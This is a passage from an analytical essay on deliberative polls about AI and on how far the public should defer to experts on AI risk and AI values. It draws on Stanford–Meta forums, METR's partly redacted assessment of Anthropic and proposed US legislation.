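1. Organisers recruit a sample that matches the population and survey its views on a list of proposals.
2. Participants get a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups, often of about ten, and agree on questions for experts.
4. A panel of experts who disagree with each other answers the questions.
5. Participants take the survey again.

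A control group takes both surveys but does nothing in between.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the goal of a deliberative poll as finding out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Althaus's simulation has a similar goal, but it infers informed opinion from people who already know a lot, whereas a deliberative poll informs people who may never have cared about the subject. If the public disagrees with AI experts mainly because it lacks information, participants should end up closer to the experts after deliberating.

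### Three ways to change a mind

Suppose Ruth, Tom and Sam attend a deliberative poll on the benefits system. Ruth reads the audit and lowers her estimate of wrongful refusals from 60% to 10%. Tom hears Joan describe waiting months for a decision and concludes that he has given too little weight to quick decisions. Sam's beliefs and values don't change, but everyone else in his group supports the system and he doesn't want to be the only one who doesn't. All three now say they support the system, though only Ruth lacked information. In the model of support, Ruth's $p$ changed and Tom's $v$ changed, but Sam's answer no longer matches his $p$ or his $v$.

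As in an information experiment, researchers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change:

$$\text{effect} = (\bar y_{\text{after}} - \bar y_{\text{before}})_{\text{participants}} - (\bar y_{\text{after}} - \bar y_{\text{before}})_{\text{controls}}$$

This measures the effect of the whole event, but doesn't distinguish Ruth's case from Tom's or Sam's. An extra survey between the briefing and the first discussion would help, because the group can't have caused a change that happened before it met.

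In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) partly isolated the effect of discussion in a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut. A random half of the participants discussed sharing tax revenue between towns and then expanding the local airport, while the other half discussed them in the reverse order. Halfway through, the researchers could compare participants who had discussed a topic with those who hadn't yet. Discussion had a much larger effect on views about revenue sharing, an obscure subject, than about the airport, which was already a prominent local issue. For the same reason, discussion would probably affect views about rules for chatbots more than views about job losses from AI, which is a more prominent issue.

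Even this design can't distinguish Tom from Sam, since people encounter arguments and social pressure in the same discussion. Stanford's AI polls with Meta are even less informative about causes, because participants took surveys only before the briefing and after the last session.

### AI in Norwegian public services

*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll in Norway about decisions much like those in the benefits example. According to the abstract on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, participants considered using AI to reallocate refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and help decide on parole. The poll had a control group, and participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses.

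Arnesen and colleagues see this as experimental support for earlier studies in which people who knew more about AI approved of it more. It is better evidence than those studies because the participants hadn't sought out the information. But they also talked to each other, so the knowledge may not have caused all of the rise in approval. And people who accept three uses of AI after learning about them may still dislike the idea of AI in general.

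### What people learned about chatbots

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a weekend of online discussions about how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report the results for 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,108 people in the control groups. These are some of the American answers:

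| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts** | | |
| Know what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate | 34% | 50% |
| Know what kind of data language models train on | 20% | 24% |
| **Expectations** | | |
| Chatbots replicate biases in their training data | 57% | 69% |
| Chatbots will make students lose the ability to think critically | 63% | 62% |
| **Policies** | | |
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user isn't told | 44% | 34% |
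| They should do so if the user is told and can delete the history | 67% | 78% |
| **Priorities** | | |
| Chatbots should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 68% | 73% |
| People may use chatbots to help their relationships only if the other person knows | 63% | 63% |

Across all five factual questions, the average share of correct answers rose from 41% to 50%. Chang and colleagues found that on questions with a single right answer, "don't know" answers fell as correct answers rose, so people were probably learning new facts more than correcting mistaken beliefs. The gains were modest, and after a weekend discussing chatbots, three-quarters of the Americans still couldn't say what data the models learn from.

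Priorities hardly changed. More people favoured limiting chatbots to companionship, but fewer answered "don't know", and the average rating rose only from 7.50 to 7.55 on a scale from 0 to 10. We would expect this if deliberation mainly changes beliefs rather than values. However, the share of Spaniards who wanted chatbots to be humanlike rose from 38% to 54%, and it is hard to think of a fact they could have learned that would explain this. Some of them may have been persuaded by a good argument for friendlier chatbots.

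### What the control groups show

Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each country. Of these 144 comparisons, 30 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about seven that one would expect by chance. Spain had eleven and the United States only four. Here are three of the American ones, as average ratings from 0 to 10:

| Chatbots should ... | Participants, before → after | Controls, before → after | Effect |
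|---|---|---|---|
| use past conversations even if the user isn't told | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.59 |
| use them if the user is told and can delete them | 6.98 → 7.50 | 7.49 → 7.50 | +0.51 |
| cite only peer-reviewed science or major news outlets | 6.41 → 6.76 | 6.96 → 6.76 | +0.55 |

The first result is convincing because both groups started with the same views, and the participants turned against secret use of their conversations much more than the controls did. Opinion moved the same way in the other three countries, although in Germany the difference could be due to chance.

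The other two results are doubtful. In both, participants began about half a point below the controls and finished level with them. If they started low by chance, their ratings would probably have risen in the second survey even without deliberation. The fourth American result, on how often a chatbot should say that it is a bot, has a similar problem.

### More hopeful, and keener on rules

The share of Americans who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 50% to 54% over the weekend. The same measure rose in all ten national samples at later forums with Meta, by between 1 and 12 percentage points (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Turkey, India and Nigeria had the largest rises, and South Africa had the smallest.

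Deliberation may not explain the whole rise. Some of it may come from trying a chatbot, as in the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues. The share of American participants who had ever used one grew from 60% to 71% between the two surveys in 2023. Chang and colleagues also did not compare participants with controls on this question, only on the policy proposals.

The most recent of these forums, in November 2025, was about glasses with a built-in AI assistant. The 319 American participants became 9 points more likely to say that AI had a positive impact on their lives. They also became more restrictive:

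| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact on my life | 38% | 47% |
| There should be no rules on using AI glasses in public | 36% | 24% |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use them there | 63% | 80% |
| I should control when the glasses process and record | 73% | 86% |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 32% | 39% |

People can therefore become both more hopeful about AI and more supportive of rules for it over a single weekend. This counts against the expectation that a better-informed public will stop asking for regulation. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because "don't know" answers fell by 7 points while the average rating barely moved. People who already had an opinion on government control mostly seem to have kept it.

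A separate forum that month brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it if, for instance, the user had to approve each action first. An objection that a safeguard can remove is probably about the chance of something going wrong or who would suffer, since someone who thought machines had no place in medicine would still object if users had to approve each action.

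*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a poll about a real law. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's law on AI systems that make or inform decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. The control groups had 273 and 67 people. The poll covered consumers' rights and developers' duties, and its questions are closer to the disputes between experts and the public than questions about smart glasses are. But each of the 52 Coloradans counts for about two percentage points, so the state sample could reveal only very large shifts.

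Colorado has since narrowed the law. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the negotiations took place against the background of a federal lawsuit and a presidential order critical of such laws. Participants judged the original proposals, so their verdicts may not apply to the current law.

### Did people move towards the experts?

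None of these forums asked a matching sample of AI experts the same questions, so the comparison is rough. Participants moved towards the experts in their overall view of AI. They also moved slightly towards them on human connection, which worries experts less than the public. The share of American participants who thought chatbots would make people feel less lonely rose from 40% to 46%.

Participants didn't change their views on critical thinking, although experts in the LEAP survey were much more likely than the public to expect AI to make people better at solving problems. Their views on fake news didn't change either, but experts and the public were already about equally worried about inaccurate information. Participants came to want more control over AI glasses, which didn't move them away from the experts, since most experts told Pew that they wanted more control over AI in their own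 lives.

In the American forums, opinion of AI's personal impact rose by 5 and 9 points, which is small next to the 52-point gap Pew found between experts and the public on a loosely similar question. The rest of the gap doesn't have to come from values, since a weekend of deliberation can't replace an expert's training. But a realistic amount of public education would probably leave most of the gap in place.

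### Arguments or social pressure

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked for signs of people like Sam, who go along with the group. If participants only drifted towards the average, the keenest supporter would still be the keenest afterwards. If they reconsidered the issue for themselves, some would overtake others. Goyal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of people. Ignoring ties, it is

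$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs who stay in the same order and $D$ is the number who swap. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If they move to 4, 5 and 6, nobody has swapped places and $\tau$ is 1. If they move to 5, 4 and 6, the first two have swapped and $\tau$ is 0.33.

In the 2023 chatbot forum, participants changed order relative to one another more than controls did on 93% of the questions. In an earlier Meta forum on virtual worlds, with over 6,000 participants in 32 countries, the figure was 97%. So participants did more than move towards the middle together. The control groups, by contrast, consistently moved closer together just from taking the survey twice. Without controls, researchers could easily mistake that convergence for a consensus produced by discussion.

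Random answers would also reshuffle people, so more reshuffling doesn't prove that they had good reasons for moving. Goyal and colleagues therefore used a language model to code 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups at a 2021 event with American colleges. Groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it. Members who hadn't spoken on the topic also did, though a little less strongly. Either persuasion or conformity could explain this, but the link between voiced support and movement was stronger when speakers backed up their views with examples and experiences, which is hard to explain if listeners were only going along with the majority.

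Statements that brought new information into the discussion had no such advantage. This is weaker evidence against the missing-information view than it seems, because everyone had received the same briefing before the groups met and may already have known the most useful facts. The event also had no control group, and nobody assigned good or bad arguments at random.

Hewitt and colleagues ran a test without group discussion. They asked 4,088 Americans about 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including the chatbot forum. Each person rated proposals on one topic, talked to one of six AI models, and then rated the proposals again. A randomly chosen three-quarters talked about the topic, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

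Ratings tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, both for proposals about AI and for those on taxes, energy and elections. They showed no such relationship among people who talked about travel. Nobody else was in the room, so pressure from fellow citizens can't explain the similarity. Facts and arguments probably account for a good part of deliberation's effect, unless people defer to a chatbot much as Sam defers to his group.

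Talking with other people seems to help narrow partisan gaps. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, but it didn't shrink after conversations with AI. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given people the answers they wanted to hear. People who hold opposing views are less likely to do that.

### Sending an AI agent instead

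Few people can give up a weekend to deliberate on every new question about AI. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether an AI agent could deliberate in a person's place. The agent interviews the person and then argues with other agents over how to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety.

The 746 human participants each tried three methods: taking part themselves, sending an agent, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent came second. It closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

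People changed their own views more when they took part themselves than when an agent took part for them, which is the more useful result for the question of information and values. An agent can report what someone thinks now, but that person misses much of the discussion that might have changed their mind. Even the people who took part themselves talked with four AI agents rather than with other citizens.

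Agents also bring a new kind of unfairness. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues measured how close the final budget came to what each represented person wanted:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |a_k - b_k|$$

Here $a_k$ is the percentage the person would give to priority $k$ and $b_k$ is the percentage the group gave it. Someone who wants a 40/30/20/10 split and gets 25/25/25/25 scores 80. Simulated people got closer to what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude also had more influence, though none of these factors has anything to do with the quality of a person's views.

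### Who sets the questions and who turns up

An advisory committee checked the briefings for the Meta forums, and outside groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked those for the forum on AI agents. These checks should catch crude bias, but somebody still has to choose which facts go in, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can do this neutrally. A briefing on the benefits system that opened with waiting times would probably produce different results from one that opened with wrongful refusals.

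The sponsor's influence on the agenda seems a more serious problem. Meta chose the four countries for the chatbot forum, and the questions were about how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should build them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists two guiding questions for the forum on agents, one of which was "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Five other companies took part in that project. Fishkin said of it, "we're building trust", which is a different aim from measuring opinion.

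Company funding can't be the whole reason people became more positive. According to NORCE's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, support also rose in Norway, where the Research Council of Norway funded the project. But Stanford researchers worked on both the Norwegian project and the company-funded one, so the Norwegian result isn't fully independent.

The people who agree to take part may also differ from the wider public. For the chatbot forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people. A third were interested, and fewer than one in ten took part. About 60% of participants had already used a chatbot, which seems very high for October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. As with LEAP's public sample, weighting can't correct for an unusual interest in the subject.

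The control group doesn't fully solve this. It came from the same pool of interested people, and Goyal and colleagues say the assignment was random. But only 39% of those invited to deliberate turned up, while 74% of the controls completed their second survey, which takes much less effort. In Germany, participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, though only about two would be expected by chance. Surveying the invitees who stayed home would have helped, but only the invitees who attended got the second survey.

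How much this matters depends on how people who did not attend would have reacted. If a weekend of deliberation affected all Americans as it did the participants, the share who see AI's impact as positive would rise by almost 5 points. If it affected only the tenth who were willing to come, the share would rise by less than half a point. The actual effect is presumably somewhere in between.

Public opinion also changes outside deliberations. In 2023, 50% of the American participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives before deliberating. In 2025, only 47% thought so even after deliberating. The samples and topics differed, but two years of living with AI may have lowered people's opinion of it more than a weekend of discussion raised it.

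The public may not accept the conclusion of a deliberating sample. In a Norwegian survey experiment, *Deliberative Mini-Publics as Political Decision Mechanism*, voters and elected representatives read about a group of either 14 or 218 citizens who had deliberated on a begging ban or a municipal merger. Most thought the group's conclusion should have a moderate influence on the decision. They were more willing to give decisive influence to a referendum, in which everyone can vote, whether or not they know much about the issue.

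## What this means for deferring to experts on AI risk

Deferring to someone, as most people do with doctors and bridge engineers, means adopting their judgement because of who they are, without weighing their reasons yourself. A decision about AI risk requires judging both how likely a harm is and how much risk is too much. Someone might sensibly defer to experts on the first but not the second.

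### Dividing the work

The best-known version of this division comes from American regulation of toxic chemicals. In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, distinguished risk assessment from risk management. In risk assessment, scientists work out whether a chemical can cause harm, how the harm grows with dose, and how much of it people take in, and from this estimate how many people it is likely to hurt. In risk management, officials weigh that estimate against costs, alternatives and public concerns, and decide what to do.

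The Council wanted agencies to keep the two tasks distinct, but it rejected moving all assessment to a separate institution. It also accepted that assessors have to make choices that science can't fully settle, such as how to extrapolate from rats to people, and it recommended written guidelines for those choices. So the original division already allowed for some of what philosophers call inductive risk.

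In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the Council argued that the people affected by a risk should help assess it, starting with the choice of which harms to study, because an accurate analysis is of little use if it answers the wrong question. In the benefits system example, the engineer might count only the wrongful refusals that officials reverse on appeal. Joan, who lives on disability benefit, could point out that many people give up before they appeal. She would be correcting a factual mistake, so the public can contribute knowledge as well as values.

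### When the facts settle the policy

Decision theory offers a simple rule for deciding which risks to accept. Suppose a harm has probability $p$ and would cause a loss $L$, and a restriction costing $C$ would prevent it. Without the restriction, the expected loss is $pL$, so the restriction is worthwhile when

$$pL > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a restriction costs £1 billion and the harm would cost £100 billion, the threshold is 1%. If the restriction would prevent the harm only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2%.

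Say a government is considering whether to hold back a new AI model for 60 days while outsiders test it, and that testing would remove the danger. The developers and a citizens' panel agree that the delay costs 1 unit, but disagree about everything else:

| | Probability of harm | Loss | Threshold | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1% | 50 | 2% | Release now |
| Citizens | 5% | 200 | 0.5% | Hold back |

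An investigation that both groups trust then settles the probability. What they want next depends on the answer:

| Agreed probability | Developers | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Release now | Release now |
| 1% | Release now | Hold back |
| 5% | Hold back | Hold back |

Settling the facts would resolve the policy disagreement only if the probability is below 0.5% or above 2%. Between those thresholds, the groups can agree on every fact and still favor opposite policies.

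Similarly, if both groups agreed on the loss but kept their own probabilities, they would both hold the model back at a loss of 200 but still disagree at a loss of 50.

A group's own stakes also affect its threshold. If the delay also cost the developers 2 units of profit, their threshold would rise to 6%, and they would not wait even if everyone agreed the probability was 5%.

Something like this may explain why Democratic and Republican politicians in the US differ in their support for regulating AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but in 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate it. Republicans may see more downsides to regulation,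 or doubt that it would work.

The thresholds in the example differ by a factor of four, but experts' estimates can differ by much more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week collaboration, the worried side's final estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was about 170 times the unworried side's. When estimates are that far apart, which experts people believe can matter more than how bad they consider the loss.

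### Which experts to believe

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who can't follow a technical argument could choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested looking at how well each expert answers the other, whether other experts agree, what credentials and interests each has, and how often each has been right. Track records are especially useful because a claim that only specialists can assess today may later become easy for anyone to check, as when an astronomer predicts the date of an eclipse.

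Goldman warned that agreement among experts is evidence only if they are at least partly independent. If a professor's students would repeat whatever she said, a hundred of them agreeing with her would add no evidence.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed similar tests in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She would have people check whether experts are qualified and honest, and whether they share their evidence and respond to criticism, then look for a consensus among the experts who pass. She argued that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could do this for climate change.

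The tests are harder to use for AI, because no group does well on all of them:

| | Track record | Consensus | Conflicts of interest | Openness to scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Expected fast progress, and it came | Strong on AI's abilities, but colleagues influence each other | Large | Low, since much of the evidence is secret |
| Academics | Tended to expect slower progress than came | Weak | Smaller, though their careers depend on the field | High, but few see unreleased models |
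| Forecasters | Known in detail, but they underestimated AI | Closer on some questions than on catastrophe | Small | High, where they publish reasons and scores |
| Outside evaluators | Short | Hard to judge, as there are few of them | They rely on companies for access | Limited by what companies let them publish |

A recent example supports the laboratories' track record. In November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Six weeks before METR's estimate, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 times or more. But being right about the speed of progress doesn't guarantee being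 right about its dangers.

Experts and forecasters sometimes agree despite their different backgrounds. In METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), both groups estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration if AI became better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The median estimate was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. This agreement is more informative than the same agreement within one company would be, although both groups may have relied on much of the same evidence.

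Conflicts of interest affect how people weigh risks as well as how they estimate them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists would suffer from a loss of control over AI but gain much less than company employees from moving faster. She works at METR but was giving her own views. If she is right, employees require a higher risk before they support restricting AI, like the developers who would lose profits from a delay. An honest employee might therefore estimate the risk accurately but give poor advice about what to do.

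People are more credible when they speak against their own interests. In October 2026, British MPs heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then questioned current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their evidence (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that someone is sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right. The people who resigned and the people whom companies send to Parliament are probably both atypical of the staff.

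### Evidence the public cannot see

Anderson's test of openness is particularly hard to apply to METR's assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

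The remaining evidence is less decisive. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader could accept that progress had sped up but still wonder whether it had doubled. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

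METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's scientific judgement as well as its honesty in reporting. Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outsiders don't have to trust the evaluators' judgement. She accepted that companies' secrets would make complete openness impossible.

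There are still good reasons to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, and it has criticised the company in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

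METR depends on AI companies for access, and they also let it use their models for free. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It did not use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, readers can't tell whether knowing about the veto made the reviewers write more cautiously.

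Outside access can also reveal what a company leaves out of its public reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. The two versions don't contradict each other, but the public one sounds more certain. Outsiders would probably not have learned of the difference if an evaluator hadn't read both.

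This is hard to reconcile with the view that the public mainly lacks information. If that were the problem, the obvious solution would be to provide the information, but Anthropic won't release it in this case. Members of the public can choose whether to defer to METR, and those who don't haven't necessarily misunderstood anything.

Elected representatives might be able to see the evidence on the public's behalf. In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason to keep the material from the public, but not from a committee that has to judge the risks.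 Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

This would let voters defer to people they can vote out, which is better than deferring to a company. But the representatives would probably need expert advisers. Hatz and colleagues asked local officials whether they were well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52% felt they were not, while 30% felt they were. National politicians have more staff, but they also face harder questions.

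### When company leaders want to slow down

In autumn 2026, some of the people who stand to gain most from AI began calling for slower development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to "pace the frontier". White writes that Amodei later proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of other frontier companies have also called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

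The public seems to agree. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September, reports a poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults surveyed later that month thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose pausing development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

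So hopeful experts and a fearful public can want the same policy, and the threshold rule helps explain why. A slowdown only delays AI's benefits, so the loss may be small compared with AI's overall value. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases may still think a 5% chance of catastrophe justifies waiting a few months.

The two sides may want a slowdown for different reasons, though. Amodei's proposal is meant to keep humans involved as AI development accelerates. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people, but when Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. About eight in ten adults also want the government to make protecting workers a high priority, roughly as many as want it to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron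 Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who pictures self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night, and two more months of safety testing would do little to help him keep his job.

The agreement doesn't look like deference either, since 74% of Americans have little or no trust in AI company leaders. Those leaders are only a handful of experts, and none of these polls put the same questions to a broad sample of AI researchers. Leaders might also favour a slowdown partly because it would hold back competitors, which makes their calls for one somewhat weaker evidence of danger.

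President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. His argument is about $C$, the cost of restriction, and combines a forecast about China with a judgement of how bad it would be to fall behind. The public gives competition with China less weight than some other goals, and slightly under half consider it a high priority for AI policy.

### Who would set the limit

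Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Unless Congress writes into the law how dangerous a model must be to be blocked, officials who answer to the president would probably decide.

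The proposals would use that power differently. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow.

The public may be no more willing to defer to politicians than to companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well. A regulator following the National Research Council's 1996 advice would involve the public before choosing a limit, perhaps through a deliberative poll on how much risk is acceptable.

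The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to others. Liability lets the company decide whether to release a model but makes it pay for any harm, which works only if the company can afford to pay. Suppose a model could cause $5 trillion of damage and its developer has assets of $500 billion. The developer can lose only a tenth of what society would lose, so the probability of that damage has to be ten times as high before the developer would hold the model back. Liability therefore can't replace a regulator for the largest risks.

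Much will depend on who has to prove what. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until the government approved it. Under a different bill that Anthropic had been circulating, which leaked in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). If nobody can show that a model is either safe or dangerous, the MONITOR Act would probably keep it off the market and the leaked bill would allow its release. Such cases may be common, given how uncertain METR was after eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

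### How far to defer

There is a good case for deferring to experts more than the public now does. Laboratory staff and evaluators can see systems that nobody else can, and experts have generally predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately than the public has. Ordinary people can't learn about a catastrophe from experience until it is too late. Even deferring to experts on values might not require the public to give up much, since German experts and the German public largely agreed about which of 71 possible developments would be better or worse.

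There may be little expertise to defer to on the biggest questions. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk young, and writes that it has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to escape human control. People who know how to train a model don't necessarily know what it will do to wages or elections. The experts with the most information also have the largest stakes, and the public can't see much of their evidence.

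These arguments mostly apply to different questions. It seems reasonable to defer to laboratory staff and evaluators on what AI can do now, and to treat their forecasts of its effects on society as one informed view among several. The case for deferring to them on how much risk to accept is much weaker. A government judging the probability of catastrophe would do better to consider the whole range of serious estimates than to rely on one expert.

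The range may not matter much for low-cost precautions. If 60 days of testing cost 0.1 units instead of 1, the developers' threshold would fall to 0.2% and the citizens' to 0.05%. Both groups would then hold the model back without first having to agree on the probability or the loss. Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards may be such a precaution, and 86% of Americans support it even if it slows development. An indefinite pause would cost far more, so people's choice of expert and their view of the loss would matter again.

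## What this means for choosing the values of AI systems

Deferring to AI experts is harder to justify when the question is how AI systems should treat people. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she wants to stop speaking to her brother and asks for help writing him a letter to say so. The chatbot could write it, ask what happened, or suggest that she wait a week. A machine-learning researcher may know how to train a model to do any of these, but that knowledge gives the researcher no evident authority on which would be best.

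Developers have to choose anyway, since even a model that simply writes the letter treats her in a particular way. Choosing the values and rules an AI system is trained to follow is called value specification.

### Are there moral experts?

People who study ethics may deserve deference on such questions, if anyone does. In *Moral Experts* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that they have an advantage, because someone who knows the main moral arguments, reasons carefully and has time to gather the facts should reach sound conclusions more often than someone who doesn't.

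The evidence for this advantage is mixed at best. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and other people in different orders. The order shouldn't matter, but it affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as anyone else's. However, quick answers to puzzles are a poor test of the careful study Singer had in mind. In any case, his argument favours ethicists and gives engineers no special standing, except on facts about what models do.

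Other philosophers think there is something wrong with moral deference even when the expert is reliable. Sarah McGrath described the puzzle in 2009. It seems sensible to believe that a mushroom is poisonous just because a biologist says so, but odd to believe that eating meat is wrong just because a philosopher says so, if you know the same facts about animals and can't see why it would be wrong. Alison Hills explains this by arguing that morality calls for understanding as well as true beliefs. Someone who only has the philosopher's word can't explain the view to others or work out whether it applies to eating oysters.

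McGrath also pointed out that we have no independent way to check who is reliable about morality. We decide whether to trust experts on facts largely by their track records, such as whether the eclipses an astronomer predicted took place, and no similar observation will show which ethicist was right.

David Enoch defends moral deference with the example of someone who tends to support wars and later regrets it, while a friend judges them better from the start. Enoch argues that this person should defer to the friend about the next war, because relying on his own judgement would put other people at greater risk of being wronged. This is a good argument for developers to seek advice, since their choices affect millions of people. But the person in the example could identify the better judge only because he later came to agree with his friend. Two people who never come to agree on moral questions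 can't identify the better judge this way.

### Being right and being in charge

Even a reliable moral expert might have no right to decide for everyone else. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund imagines asking such an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to choose his meals.

Estlund argues that power over other people needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Any list of moral experts would fail this test, because some people could reasonably suspect the experts of biases that nobody has yet identified. Estlund thinks competence matters but isn't enough to justify authority. In his view, democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would.

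People who dislike one chatbot for writing greeting cards can use another, so its company could fairly reply that it sells a product and isn't anyone's boss. But Joan can't choose which model decides her benefit claim. Even people who can switch may find that the models give similar answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the answers of leading language models did.

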